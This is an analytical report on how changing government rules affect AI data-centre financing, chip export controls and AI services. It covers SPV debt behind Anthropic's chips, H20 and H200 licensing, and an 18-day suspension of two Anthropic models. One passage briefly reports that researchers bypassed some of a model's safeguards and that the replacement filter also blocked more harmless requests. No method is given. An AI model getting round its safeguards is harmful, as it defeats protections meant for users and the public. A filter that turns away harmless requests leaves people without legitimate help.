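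A treaty claim can win an investor compensation but does not normally reopen a site. Ontario stopped offshore wind projects while the developer Windstream held a contract to sell power from one. A tribunal found that the province had left the company's position unresolved and awarded Windstream 25.2 million Canadian dollars. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company, claimed €4.3 billion after Germany decided in 2011 to close nuclear plants early, and settled for €1.425 billion in 2021.

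Governments usually pay. ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, found that they had complied or settled in about 90 percent of cases with a known outcome. But a claim may still be worth little to someone deciding whether to build. Suppose a policy reversal would cost an investor $100 million, and the investor has an even chance of winning a claim. If it wins, it is awarded a third of the loss, the share Vattenfall recovered, and has a 90 percent chance of collecting the money after eight years. At a 10 percent discount rate, the claim is worth about $7 million today, or about $10 million if the tribunal adds 5 percent interest. In Rodrik's example, a 10 percent yearly chance of reversal requires 7.5 points of extra return. Protection worth a tenth of the loss would reduce that only to about 6.7 points.

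Political risk insurance pays faster if the loss fits the policy. The World Bank's insurer, MIGA, covers up to 90 percent of an equity investment and 95 percent of a loan, usually for up to 15 years. But it insures cross-border investments in developing countries, so most projects in the AI boom don't qualify. Policies typically exclude losses from fair, general regulation. A policy against a government breaking its contract usually pays only after the investor has won an arbitration award and the government has refused to pay it. It therefore covers nonpayment of an award, which is the problem Spain's creditors have, but doesn't spare investors the years it can take to win one.

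These protections also normally cover only the actions of the government where the investment is. An American company with a data centre in Abu Dhabi could obtain a promise from the Emirati government, rely on a treaty that binds that government, and insure against expropriation. If the US Commerce Department then stopped exports of replacement chips, the Emirati government would not have broken its promise, and the company could not normally recover its losses through any of the three. Some trade insurers cover the cancellation of an export licence, but mainly for sellers waiting to deliver particular goods, not for the owner of a data centre that needs new chips every five or six years.

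## How do lenders price the risk that rules will change?

Owners cannot insure a data centre against most changes in the rules, so some of the risk stays with their lenders. A lender can charge more interest, lend less, or ask a financially stronger company to cover the losses. The largest AI financings of 2026 depend heavily on this kind of support. It is much harder to tell whether lenders also charge more interest for policy risk, because a loan's interest rate reflects all of its risks together.

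### Turning a lease into a loan

Suppose an AI developer agrees to pay an SPV $1 billion at the end of each year for five years to use its chips. At 5.75 percent interest, those payments can repay a loan of $4.24 billion. At 8.5 percent they can repay only $3.94 billion. Any risk that leads lenders to charge a higher rate therefore also reduces how much the SPV can borrow against the same lease. In this example, the SPV would have to raise another $300 million elsewhere.

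Lenders like SPVs because a company with one lease and one set of chips is easy to assess. But an SPV has no other income if the tenant stops paying, and its owner may have put in very little money. An Apollo company provided $800 million of equity for the SPV that buys Anthropic's chips, according to 张's report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单*. That is about 2 percent of the SPV's funding, so it would absorb only a small loss before the lenders lost money.

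### Who loses if Anthropic stops paying?

According to Epoch AI, the SPV has arranged $34.5 billion of debt in three layers. The $6 billion A1 layer pays 1 percentage point more than US Treasury bonds, and the $24 billion A2 layer pays 5.75 percent. Investors in these two layers have Broadcom's support and the first claim on the SPV's money. The $4.5 billion B layer pays 8.5 percent, but its investors have no support from Broadcom and receive money only after the A1 and A2 investors.

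If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The A1 and A2 investors receive the proceeds first, and Broadcom then pays what the SPV still owes them, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The table shows a simplified default in which the SPV owes the full $34.5 billion and no interest.

| The racks sell for | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 investors lose | B investors lose |
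|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $1.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
| Nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

The actual losses should be smaller, because the lenders release the money over a little more than a year and the SPV repays it over five years.

B investors lose everything if the racks sell for less than $30 billion, or 87 percent of the debt. They would have wanted more interest than A2 investors even if Broadcom had promised A2 investors nothing. The 2.75-percentage-point difference between the two layers therefore compensates B investors both for being repaid last and for having no support, so Epoch AI treats it as an upper bound on the value of the support. On $24 billion, the difference comes to $660 million a year.

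Broadcom's support could be worth less than half of that. Suppose lenders expect the racks to sell for half the debt, or $17.25 billion, after a default. B investors would lose everything, and without Broadcom the A1 and A2 investors would lose 42.5 percent. If B investors want 2.75 points for the risk of losing everything, A2 investors should want about 1.2 points for the risk of losing 42.5 percent. Broadcom's promise would then save about $280 million a year on the A2 layer, and more if lenders expected a lower resale price.

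Broadcom has to pay only if Anthropic defaults and the racks then sell for too little. The cause of the default doesn't matter, so a government order that ruined Anthropic's business should count the same as a fall in demand. An A2 investor can therefore worry less about what governments do to Anthropic and more about whether Broadcom could pay. But the two risks are linked because Broadcom designs AI chips. A severe restriction on AI could bankrupt Anthropic, reduce the resale value of the racks and cut Broadcom's sales at the same time. Broadcom already had $65 billion of debt and $19.6 billion of cash in early May, and the rating agency S&P considered the promise to pay slightly negative for Broadcom's credit, as 张 reports.

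### Google's support for the buildings

The owners of the five data centres that will house Anthropic's chips have borrowed about $15.2 billion with Google's support. If Fluidstack stops paying rent at Lake Mariner, Google can pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire shares in the developer, TeraWulf.

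Google's promise to support the leases at Lake Mariner takes effect only when the lease on each building begins. If a permit dispute or a late grid connection stops a building from opening, lenders have to rely on the commitment of TeraWulf, a much smaller company than Google, to finish the work. Lenders are therefore most exposed to local government before a building opens, when they also have the least collateral to sell.

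The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75 percent despite Google's support. Epoch AI suggests that investors are charging for possible construction delays and the limits on what Google has promised. This seems reasonable, but the debt differs from the A2 chip debt in too many ways for us to price either risk by comparing the two.

Spreading the buildings across five projects gives lenders some protection against local rules, because a county can stop only the site within its borders. The protection is uneven because the largest project, Meridian Arc, has $5.7 billion of the debt, or 38 percent. Spreading the buildings also does not protect lenders from a national rule that damages Anthropic, the customer at all five sites.

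A lender could instead ask the tenant to carry the grid risk, by making rent due once the building's shell is complete, with or without electricity. Morgan Stanley put this clause at the top of a list of terms it wanted in data-centre bonds, according to *摩根士丹利：蓝潮冻结数据中心建设* (2026), a blog post on the Chinese news portal 新浪网. Only one of 20 junk-rated bonds, which have a relatively high risk of default, had the clause. The post is a weak source for the exact count, but the clause is probably rare, because few tenants would willingly pay rent on a building without power.

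### A rough price for a rule change

To cover a risk, a lender needs extra interest roughly equal to the yearly probability of the event multiplied by the share of the loan the lender would lose. If a policy event has a 2 percent chance each year and would cost the lender half the loan, the lender needs about 1 extra percentage point, or $100 million a year on a $10 billion loan. Rodrik's calculation for investors in reforming countries has the same form.

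For a one-year loan, a lender who wants only to break even on average needs

extra interest = pL(1 + r) / (1 − p)

where p is the probability of the event, L is the share of the loan lost and r is the interest rate without this risk. With r at 5 percent, the example gives 1.07 points, so the simple rule is close enough when the probability is small.

Choosing the probability is the hard part. Banks have decades of records on how often companies with a given credit rating default, but nothing similar for orders that take AI models offline. If the yearly probability is between 1 and 5 percent, the right charge on the $10 billion loan is between $50 million and $250 million a year.

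A new rule can also raise both the probability of default and the size of the loss. Suppose a borrower has a 2 percent yearly chance of defaulting for ordinary business reasons, which would cost lenders 30 percent of the loan. It has a further 1 percent chance of defaulting because of a new rule, which would cost them 70 percent because the same rule makes the chips harder to sell. To cover expected losses, lenders need to charge 0.6 percentage points a year for the ordinary risk and 0.7 for the rule. The rule would account for a third of expected defaults but more than half of expected losses.

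A single rule change can also cause losses on many loans at once. A bank might have 100 loans of $100 million, each with a 2 percent yearly chance of losing half its value. If the risks are independent, the bank loses about $100 million in a typical year. If they all depend on one national rule, it loses nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $5 billion in the other. The average loss is the same, but the bank needs much more capital to survive the bad year, and it will charge borrowers for that.

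Lenders suffer when rules get worse but gain little when they get better. Take a project that is certain to earn 130 and owes its lenders 100. If unstable rules make it equally likely to earn 80 or 180, its average earnings are still 130. But the lenders now receive 80 or 100, an average of 90, while the owners' average rises from 30 to 40. The lenders would have to ask for 120 to receive 100 on average. Policy volatility can therefore raise the cost of debt even if the rules are no stricter on average, and owners may mind it less than lenders do.

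A higher interest rate compensates a lender for risk only up to a point, because larger interest payments make the borrower more likely to default. A lender worried about a company with interest bills as large as CoreWeave's may do better to lend less or ask for faster repayment.

### Export rules and second-hand chips

A lender that seizes chips after a default has to sell them or rent them out, and export rules affect who can bid. Suppose selling the used chips would repay half of a loan if anyone could buy them, but only 35 percent if the rules confined the sale to American buyers. The restriction would raise the loss after a default from 50 to 65 percent of the loan. With a 2 percent yearly chance of default, the lender would need another 0.3 percentage points of interest to cover the added risk, or $30 million a year on a $10 billion loan.

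The effect is modest because the resale price matters only if the borrower defaults. It would be larger if the new rule also made default more likely, perhaps by cutting the borrower off from foreign customers. If the yearly chance of default doubled to 4 percent, the total charge would rise from 1 point to 2.6 points.

American re-export rules can also apply when American-designed chips move from one foreign country to another, so a lender that seized racks in the Gulf might need permission to ship them to a buyer elsewhere. Rule changes can also widen the market, as the July 2026 change for the Emirates did. More bidders would help a lender facing a loss, but the lender can't collect more than the borrower owes.

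Broadcom bears most of this risk on Anthropic's racks. In the simplified default, if the racks sell for between $1 billion and $30 billion, Broadcom pays one more dollar for each dollar that export rules take off the price. The A1 and A2 investors lose nothing in that range, and the B investors have already lost everything.

There is little evidence on whether lenders adjust their terms for export rules. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), which announced a second financing for Anthropic, mentions trade restrictions only in a general list of risks to Broadcom's business. Epoch AI's account of the first financing gives the interest rate on each layer of the financing but lists no separate charge for a narrower resale market. The loan agreements could still restrict where the racks may go or require faster repayment if the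 rules change without outsiders knowing about these terms.

A fall in memory prices could reduce the resale price of a lender's collateral more than losing some foreign bidders would. A shortage of memory chips has made new AI systems unusually expensive. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, estimates that using a new system bought in 2026 costs about 3.2 times as much as running an older one that its owner has already paid off, for the same amount of data moved through memory. If memory prices return to normal in 2028, as they do in one of Matsuoka's two scenarios, buyers could replace racks financed in 2026 for much less than they originally cost.

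### What official bodies and rating agencies say

*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), Bulletin 120 of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), compares what AI companies and other companies pay for private credit, which is lending by investment funds directly to companies. AI companies paid on average 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, and other companies paid 6.1. The difference remained insignificant after adjusting for the loans' size and length and the borrowers' location and age.

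If that 0.1 point were entirely a charge for policy risk, it would cover a 0.2 percent yearly chance of losing half the loan, or one such loss in 500 years. Lenders who had watched governments rewrite chip rules repeatedly would surely want more. But the comparison can't prove that they ignored policy, because the AI group also includes cloud and data companies that may never build a data centre, and borrowers in other industries face policy risks too.

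Aldasoro and colleagues see a conflict between these ordinary interest rates and the very high share prices of AI companies. Either lenders are underestimating the risk, or shareholders are overestimating future profits. The bulletin lists construction, access to power and dependence on a few tenants as specific risks of AI projects. Governments influence all three, but the bulletin does not treat changing rules as a separate risk.

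BIS's later article *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) focuses more on who would bear a loss. It uses the term "shadow borrowing" for debt that separate companies issue with the support of hyperscalers' leases and guarantees. Insurers and private credit funds hold much of this debt, and banks lend to the companies that issue it. If a guarantor has to pay, or a fund stops refinancing a project, the trouble can spread to the other parties. The Bank of England similarly warned in December 2025 that a fall in asset prices could cause losses on AI lending and threaten financial stability.

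Rating agencies have also focused on the amount of debt. In September 2026 Moody's put the hyperscalers' financial commitments at $2.8 trillion, eight times the 2023 level, according to Ifeng's account of a Goldman Sachs credit report (November 2026). S&P warned in October that the margin for error in AI finance was narrowing, and later lowered its outlook for Broadcom and Meta, citing off-balance-sheet obligations. None of these warnings prices policy risk, though large commitments leave a company less able to cope with a bad rule.

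### The sell-off of autumn 2026

American voters gave Democrats control of Congress on 3 November 2026, and many of the winning candidates had promised to restrict data centres. Two days later, the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent. That day, investment-grade bonds from AI companies yielded 1.48 percentage points more than Treasury bonds, compared with 0.77 points more for the rest of the market, according to MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026).

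*Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), The Culled Criterion's AI-assisted summary of a Reuters report, reports that lenders became more reluctant to finance AI projects after a sell-off that some investors blamed on the election. Lenders were more reluctant even when large technology companies provided guarantees, and they began to examine customers' rights to end their leases. One fund manager quoted in the summary expected lenders to wait and see what the Democrats did.

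But lenders had been asking for better terms for weeks before the vote. In mid-October, investors were buying insurance against default by CoreWeave and Oracle (DiMauro, 2026, *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes*). A $5 billion debt offering for a Norwegian project backed by Anthropic carried high interest and a credit-rating provision (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026, *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*). Nebius gave up on a bond sale the same month.

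The second Broadcom financing nearly failed in October too. According to 董's *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资*, which summarises reports by the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, some banks considered leaving because they thought the interest was too low for the risk. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, kept them by agreeing to higher interest and stronger protection against losses. The banks were worried about rising interest rates and AI risk in general, and many had not yet sold their earlier AI loans.

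The amount of new debt is a strong alternative explanation for the fall in bond prices. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had sold $296 billion of bonds by early November, about $67 billion of it after late October. Goldman had forecast $250 billion for the whole year. When companies sell so many bonds in a few days, they usually have to offer higher interest rates to find buyers, whoever wins the election. Ifeng reports that AI companies selling new bonds in early November offered about 0.18 percentage points more than their existing bonds paid, compared with less than 0.07 points for other companies.

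The 0.71-point gap between AI bonds and the rest of the market also limits how much investors could have been charging for policy risk. If the whole gap were a charge for that risk, it would cover a 1.4 percent yearly chance of an event that wiped out half the bonds' value. The true charge was probably much smaller, since the gap also reflected heavy bond issuance and doubts about AI revenue.

Goldman's economists thought local construction bans could affect about 45 percent of planned American data-centre capacity, but expected the bans to be short-lived. A short ban would delay rent but leave the building intact, so lenders would lose much less than half the loan. Their loss would depend on who paid the interest during the ban.

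A ban could help some lenders. If companies built fewer data centres, owners of existing ones could charge more rent. Companies would also sell fewer new bonds, which some investors told MarketWatch could support the prices of existing bonds. The election was therefore bad news mainly for lenders financing unfinished buildings, and general bond prices combine their losses with other lenders' possible gains.

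### Is there too little money or too little information?

The B layer is the best evidence for Epoch AI's view that finance will not soon hold back the leading labs, because investors put $4.5 billion directly at risk on Anthropic and its chips. Epoch AI also expected later deals to be larger and cheaper if the first ones performed well.

Lenders were willing to risk more on Anthropic in October than in June, but at a higher price. The October financing was for $63 billion, of which about $43.5 billion was senior debt supported by Broadcom, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report. The share without Broadcom's support therefore rose from 13 percent in June to about 31 percent. Anthropic was reportedly offering Blackstone more than 10 percent on the new debt, compared with 8.5 percent on the B layer in June (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Offers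 Blackstone Over 10% Yield on a Junk-Rated Chip Deal* (2026), which relies on a social-media post).

Companies without such strong support had more trouble borrowing. Morgan Stanley struggled to sell about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data centre run by Lambda, even after roughly doubling the interest it offered, according to 董. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore fits Anthropic well, but not every company that rents out chips. Broadcom's ability to support debt is also limited. It could owe about $72.5 billion across the two financings if all the supported debt were outstanding and the racks were worthless. Moody's has warned that Broadcom's risk will grow if it makes several such deals close together.

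Critics worry more about lenders taking risks they can't judge than about a shortage of money. 张 cites a Financial Times report that some investors bidding in the June financing had not seen Anthropic's financial data. *Data Centers Getting Easier to Finance, Harder to Build* (Hunter, 2026) explains that in August, staff at the US securities regulator said many data-centre bonds fall outside rules written after the 2008 financial crisis. Those rules make sellers of bonds backed by car loans or mortgages keep part of the risk, disclose information and check the underlying loans. Hunter points out that Pennsylvania and Texas tightened their conditions for data centres in the same month, making the buildings harder to approve even as their bonds became easier to sell.

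Matsuoka objects that the whole sector depends on demand. In that model, the amount of AI output customers buy has to roughly double every year for four years to pay for the planned capacity. Because suppliers also lend to their customers and guarantee their debts, a shortfall at one company could spread quickly.

The two views are compatible, since lenders can supply plenty of money and still charge too little for it. Some of the missing information is now available, because Anthropic published its accounts on the day of the October financing. But even with better disclosure, lenders would not know how likely Congress is to restrict AI. Large private lenders can at least negotiate protective terms, while ordinary bond buyers have to accept the terms on offer or not buy.

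The banks plan to sell about $21 billion of the second Broadcom financing as bonds, possibly as early as the first quarter of 2027. They have promised to cap the interest on their loans. If bond buyers demand more than the capped rate, the banks will have to sell at a loss or keep the debt, which would leave them less room to finance the next project.

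## How have changing export rules affected chip orders and AI services?

Lenders and builders can study the effects of export rules because Washington has changed the rules repeatedly since January 2025 and chip companies have had to report the costs. One change in April 2025 led Nvidia and AMD to write off about $5.3 billion of inventory and supply commitments. In June 2026 the government extended export controls from chips to AI services, a change whose cost is much harder to measure.

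### A worldwide rule that never took hold

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before it left office. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains that the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen countries could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes faced an effective ban, and everyone else faced caps and security conditions. American hyperscalers would have had to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the rule also introduced the first US controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models.

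Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The rule nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes how this could mislead exporters. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies with Chinese headquarters, even if the chips were going to a third country. The 2025 announcement did not suspend that requirement, as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026. An exporter that had taken the announcement as permission to supply a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia could have been breaking the law for a year.

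### The H20 and the 15 percent bargain

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China, limiting its performance to stay within the 2023 US export limits. On 9 April 2025 officials told Nvidia that the H20 would need an export licence, and five days later they said the requirement would last indefinitely. AMD learned that its MI308 chip would need a licence too. In July both companies said the government had promised to grant the licences. In August President Trump confirmed that the government would receive 15 percent of the revenue from the licensed sales in return.

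Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected 15 percent or more, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it. The legal basis was weak because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia could not be sure that the rate would stay at 15 percent or that a court would allow the arrangement.

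By then China was also discouraging purchases of the H20. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied, and officials pressed Chinese companies not to buy it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October. Even if the 15 percent applied to all of those sales, the US government's share would have been about $7.5 million.

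A seller now needed permission from two governments. If each independently had an even chance of allowing sales in a given year, both would allow them in one year out of four, on average.

### New terms for the H200

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms on 15 January. Officials would consider each application individually instead of presuming they would refuse it. The exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay any American order, and that it would ship China no more than half the volume of the product it had shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from the shipments.

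The test also gave the government a way to collect money. Nvidia's supplier TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China must first enter the United States for testing, where they incur a 25 percent tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. EMARKETER's *Big Tech plans for fragility after Trump's first year tightens trade rules* describes the charge as 25 percent of sales revenue, but a tariff depends on the value declared at import. A chip declared at $20,000 and sold for $25,000 would incur a $5,000 tariff, whereas 25 percent of the revenue would be $6,250. An import tariff also avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, so the arrangement was probably legally safer than its predecessor.

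Export approvals have not reliably led to deliveries. By May 2026, BIS had approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell. But the records, which a House committee released in November, mark the approvals as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026).

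China let in the first H200s in August under its own import licences, which it also granted case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. That condition conflicted with the American rule, under which BIS still presumed it would refuse sales to Chinese companies outside China and Macau. Hong Kong was one of the few places where buyers could meet both governments' rules, because American export rules treat it as part of China.

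About 600,000 H200s were in storage there in November, waiting for Beijing's approval, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion. Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter ended 25 October, so either it had not yet booked most of those chips as sales or the estimate is too high.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Either Beijing's import limits or the new rules the American government released that week would explain the decision.

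### Chips abroad, customers in China

The new rules, which took effect on 19 November, deal with Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips, wherever they are going, if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed in the export rules. About 760 H200s would reach it, so a fairly small data centre could exceed it.

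BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though American-owned buyers there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. At the same time, it finally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule, so companies that had learned to predict the bureau's decisions could rely less on that experience.

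Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". Suppose a Malaysian operator has a Chinese tenant that owes $100 million a year for three more years. If the operator can't get a licence, it has to choose between $300 million of contracted rent and its supply of new American chips. Its lenders may lose either way, because the loan depends on the rent now and on replacement chips later. The United States has also loosened some rules in 2026, as it did for the United Arab Emirates in July, so an operator's prospects can depend heavily on which country it chose.

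### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told senior officials about the research, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

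Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. The department threatened civil and criminal penalties (Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*), but its letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

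On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, wrote to the Commerce Department to ask what evidence it had relied on, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to have the requirement lifted (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026).

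A second letter on 26 June let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff for joint research and a significant amount of compute. Anthropic did not describe these promises as conditions for lifting the controls, but other developers could reasonably expect to be asked for similar commitments.

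Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the order was justified. The government did not publish its evidence. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same software flaws, but it had an obvious interest in saying so. Some observers suspected that officials had singled the company out, partly because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February.

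### What an is-informed letter does

The Commerce Department normally sets licence requirements by publishing rules that apply to every exporter. It can also privately tell one company, in an "is-informed" letter, that particular transactions need a licence. Officials have often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, and a public rule often follows.

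The Anthropic letter went much further. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one of the letter's two legal grounds was a power to stop goods from reaching foreign military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department used that power to require licences for every foreign person. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although three of its own advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had taken the opposite view of cloud software and companies had relied on them for years. A careful lawyer reading the published rules on 11 June would probably have concluded that Anthropic needed no licence.

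This makes the risk very difficult to insure. An insurer can't estimate how often such letters arrive if most of them stay secret, and it can't assess a company's chances of receiving one without published criteria. The company knows more than the insurer about its safeguards and its relations with officials, so the companies most likely to buy cover would be those most likely to claim. The insurer also can't predict how long an order will last. A policy that paid $10 million for each day of lost sales would have cost the insurer $180 million for the June order, but $3.65 billion for an order that lasted a year.

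A customer who can't read the letter also can't check whether it required the provider to stop the service, and a provider that obeys a government order usually owes no compensation. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most customers had no contractual remedy, which may be why Legion sued the government and not Anthropic.

The two sides could write a clause that depends only on the interruption, such as one that lets the customer reduce its minimum payment or leave if a named model is unavailable for more than 48 hours. That would protect the customer without anyone having to see the letter, but the provider would lose income while it still owed its cloud suppliers. Customers can also keep a substitute ready. Anthropic's older models stayed available in June, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that before switching, a company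 may have to test a replacement and check its promises to its own customers.

### Lost sales

The H20 provides the best evidence, because Nvidia and AMD had to put figures in their accounts.

| Company and period | Charges for inventory and supply commitments | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, February to April 2025 | $4.5 billion | $2.5 billion of H20s it could not ship |
| Nvidia, May to July 2025 | $180 million reversed | About $8 billion of H20 sales missing from its forecast |
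| AMD, April to June 2025 | About $800 million | Part of an expected $1.5 billion loss for 2025 |
| AMD, October to December 2025 | About $360 million reversed | About $390 million of MI308 sales to China |
| Nvidia, August to October 2026 | None reported for the halt | $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China, and none in the next forecast |

The charges are solid evidence because Nvidia and AMD both attributed them to the licence requirement and recorded them within weeks. The companies later recovered about a tenth of the $5.3 billion, when Nvidia sold some H20s outside China and AMD obtained licences. The lost revenue, about $12 billion in all, is less certain because it depends on what the companies thought Chinese customers would have bought.

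Adding the charges to the lost revenue would overstate the damage. Suppose a company has spent $4 billion on chips that it expects to sell for $10 billion. A ban turns an expected profit of $6 billion into a loss of $4 billion, so the company is $10 billion worse off, not $14 billion.

Unsold H20s were especially hard to redirect, because Nvidia had built the chip to fit one country's rules and buyers elsewhere could get faster ones. A general-purpose chip is easier to redirect when other customers are waiting. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion over the next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). But Kress expected demand for newer chips to make up for the lost revenue. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, the rules affect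 who gets the chips more than how much Nvidia earns.

There is little evidence of lost sales at Anthropic. The company gave no figure in its statements on the order, and customers had been using the new models for only three days. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If the two models would have brought in a tenth of that, Anthropic lost around $330 million over the 18 days without them, minus whatever customers spent on older models instead. Some customers may have suffered more in proportion, as Legion claims in its court complaint, though that is only Legion's side of the case.

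### Changed supply plans

Chip companies order from their factories months ahead, so a rule change affects chips that haven't been made yet. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge covered purchase commitments to suppliers as well as finished inventory, which shows that the April 2025 decision disrupted forward orders. Later reports suggest that Nvidia's plans changed repeatedly. In July 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered another 300,000 H20s from TSMC. By late August, after Beijing intervened, news outlets reported that Nvidia had told suppliers to stop work on the chip. In December, Reuters reported that Chinese companies wanted more than 2 million H200s for 2026, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. These reports rely on unnamed sources, but they agree with what Nvidia told investors about its sales.

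There is much less evidence that buyers of compute changed their plans. Operators in Southeast Asia now have a strong reason to separate their Chinese customers from the rest or find new tenants, but the rule that created it is only weeks old. Anthropic kept adding cloud commitments after June, though compute was scarce at the time.

### Customers abroad

Many commentators expected foreign customers to look for suppliers whose services Washington cannot cut off. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point to three announcements that followed the order. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published one a day later, and a Japanese lab advertised a model free of export-control risk. Customers can download an open model's weights and run them on their own hardware, so no government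 can easily withdraw access.

Developers take months to train a model, so the order can't be why the first two exist, although it may well have influenced their timing and marketing. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open models grew from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Much of that growth must have come before June, and the models' low prices are a simpler explanation. OpenRouter's figures also exclude customers who buy directly from a developer.

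Governments may react more strongly than companies do. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned against building on models that might be switched off overnight. They compare the situation to satellite navigation, where the mere possibility that the United States would deny access to GPS persuaded Europe, Russia and China to pay for their own systems, even though European countries were American allies. A similar shift could plausibly happen over a decade, but the comparison is little help in estimating how many customers Anthropic lost in 2026.

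A better test would compare Anthropic's customers inside and outside the United States. Both groups lost the models for the same 18 days, but foreign customers have more reason to fear a repeat. If foreign customers' spending grew more slowly after July than that of similar American customers, fear of another order would be a likely cause. Anthropic has the records to make that comparison.

### Should export controls be easy to change?

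Officials have good reasons to keep their options open, because technology can quickly overtake a detailed rule. A week after the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model at about 4 percent of the price of OpenAI's comparable model. Rhodium Group warned at the time that the rule's fixed caps and ratios could become obsolete. Threats can also appear quickly. In June 2026, the government sent its letter three days after the release of Fable 5, too soon for any legislature to have debated a response.

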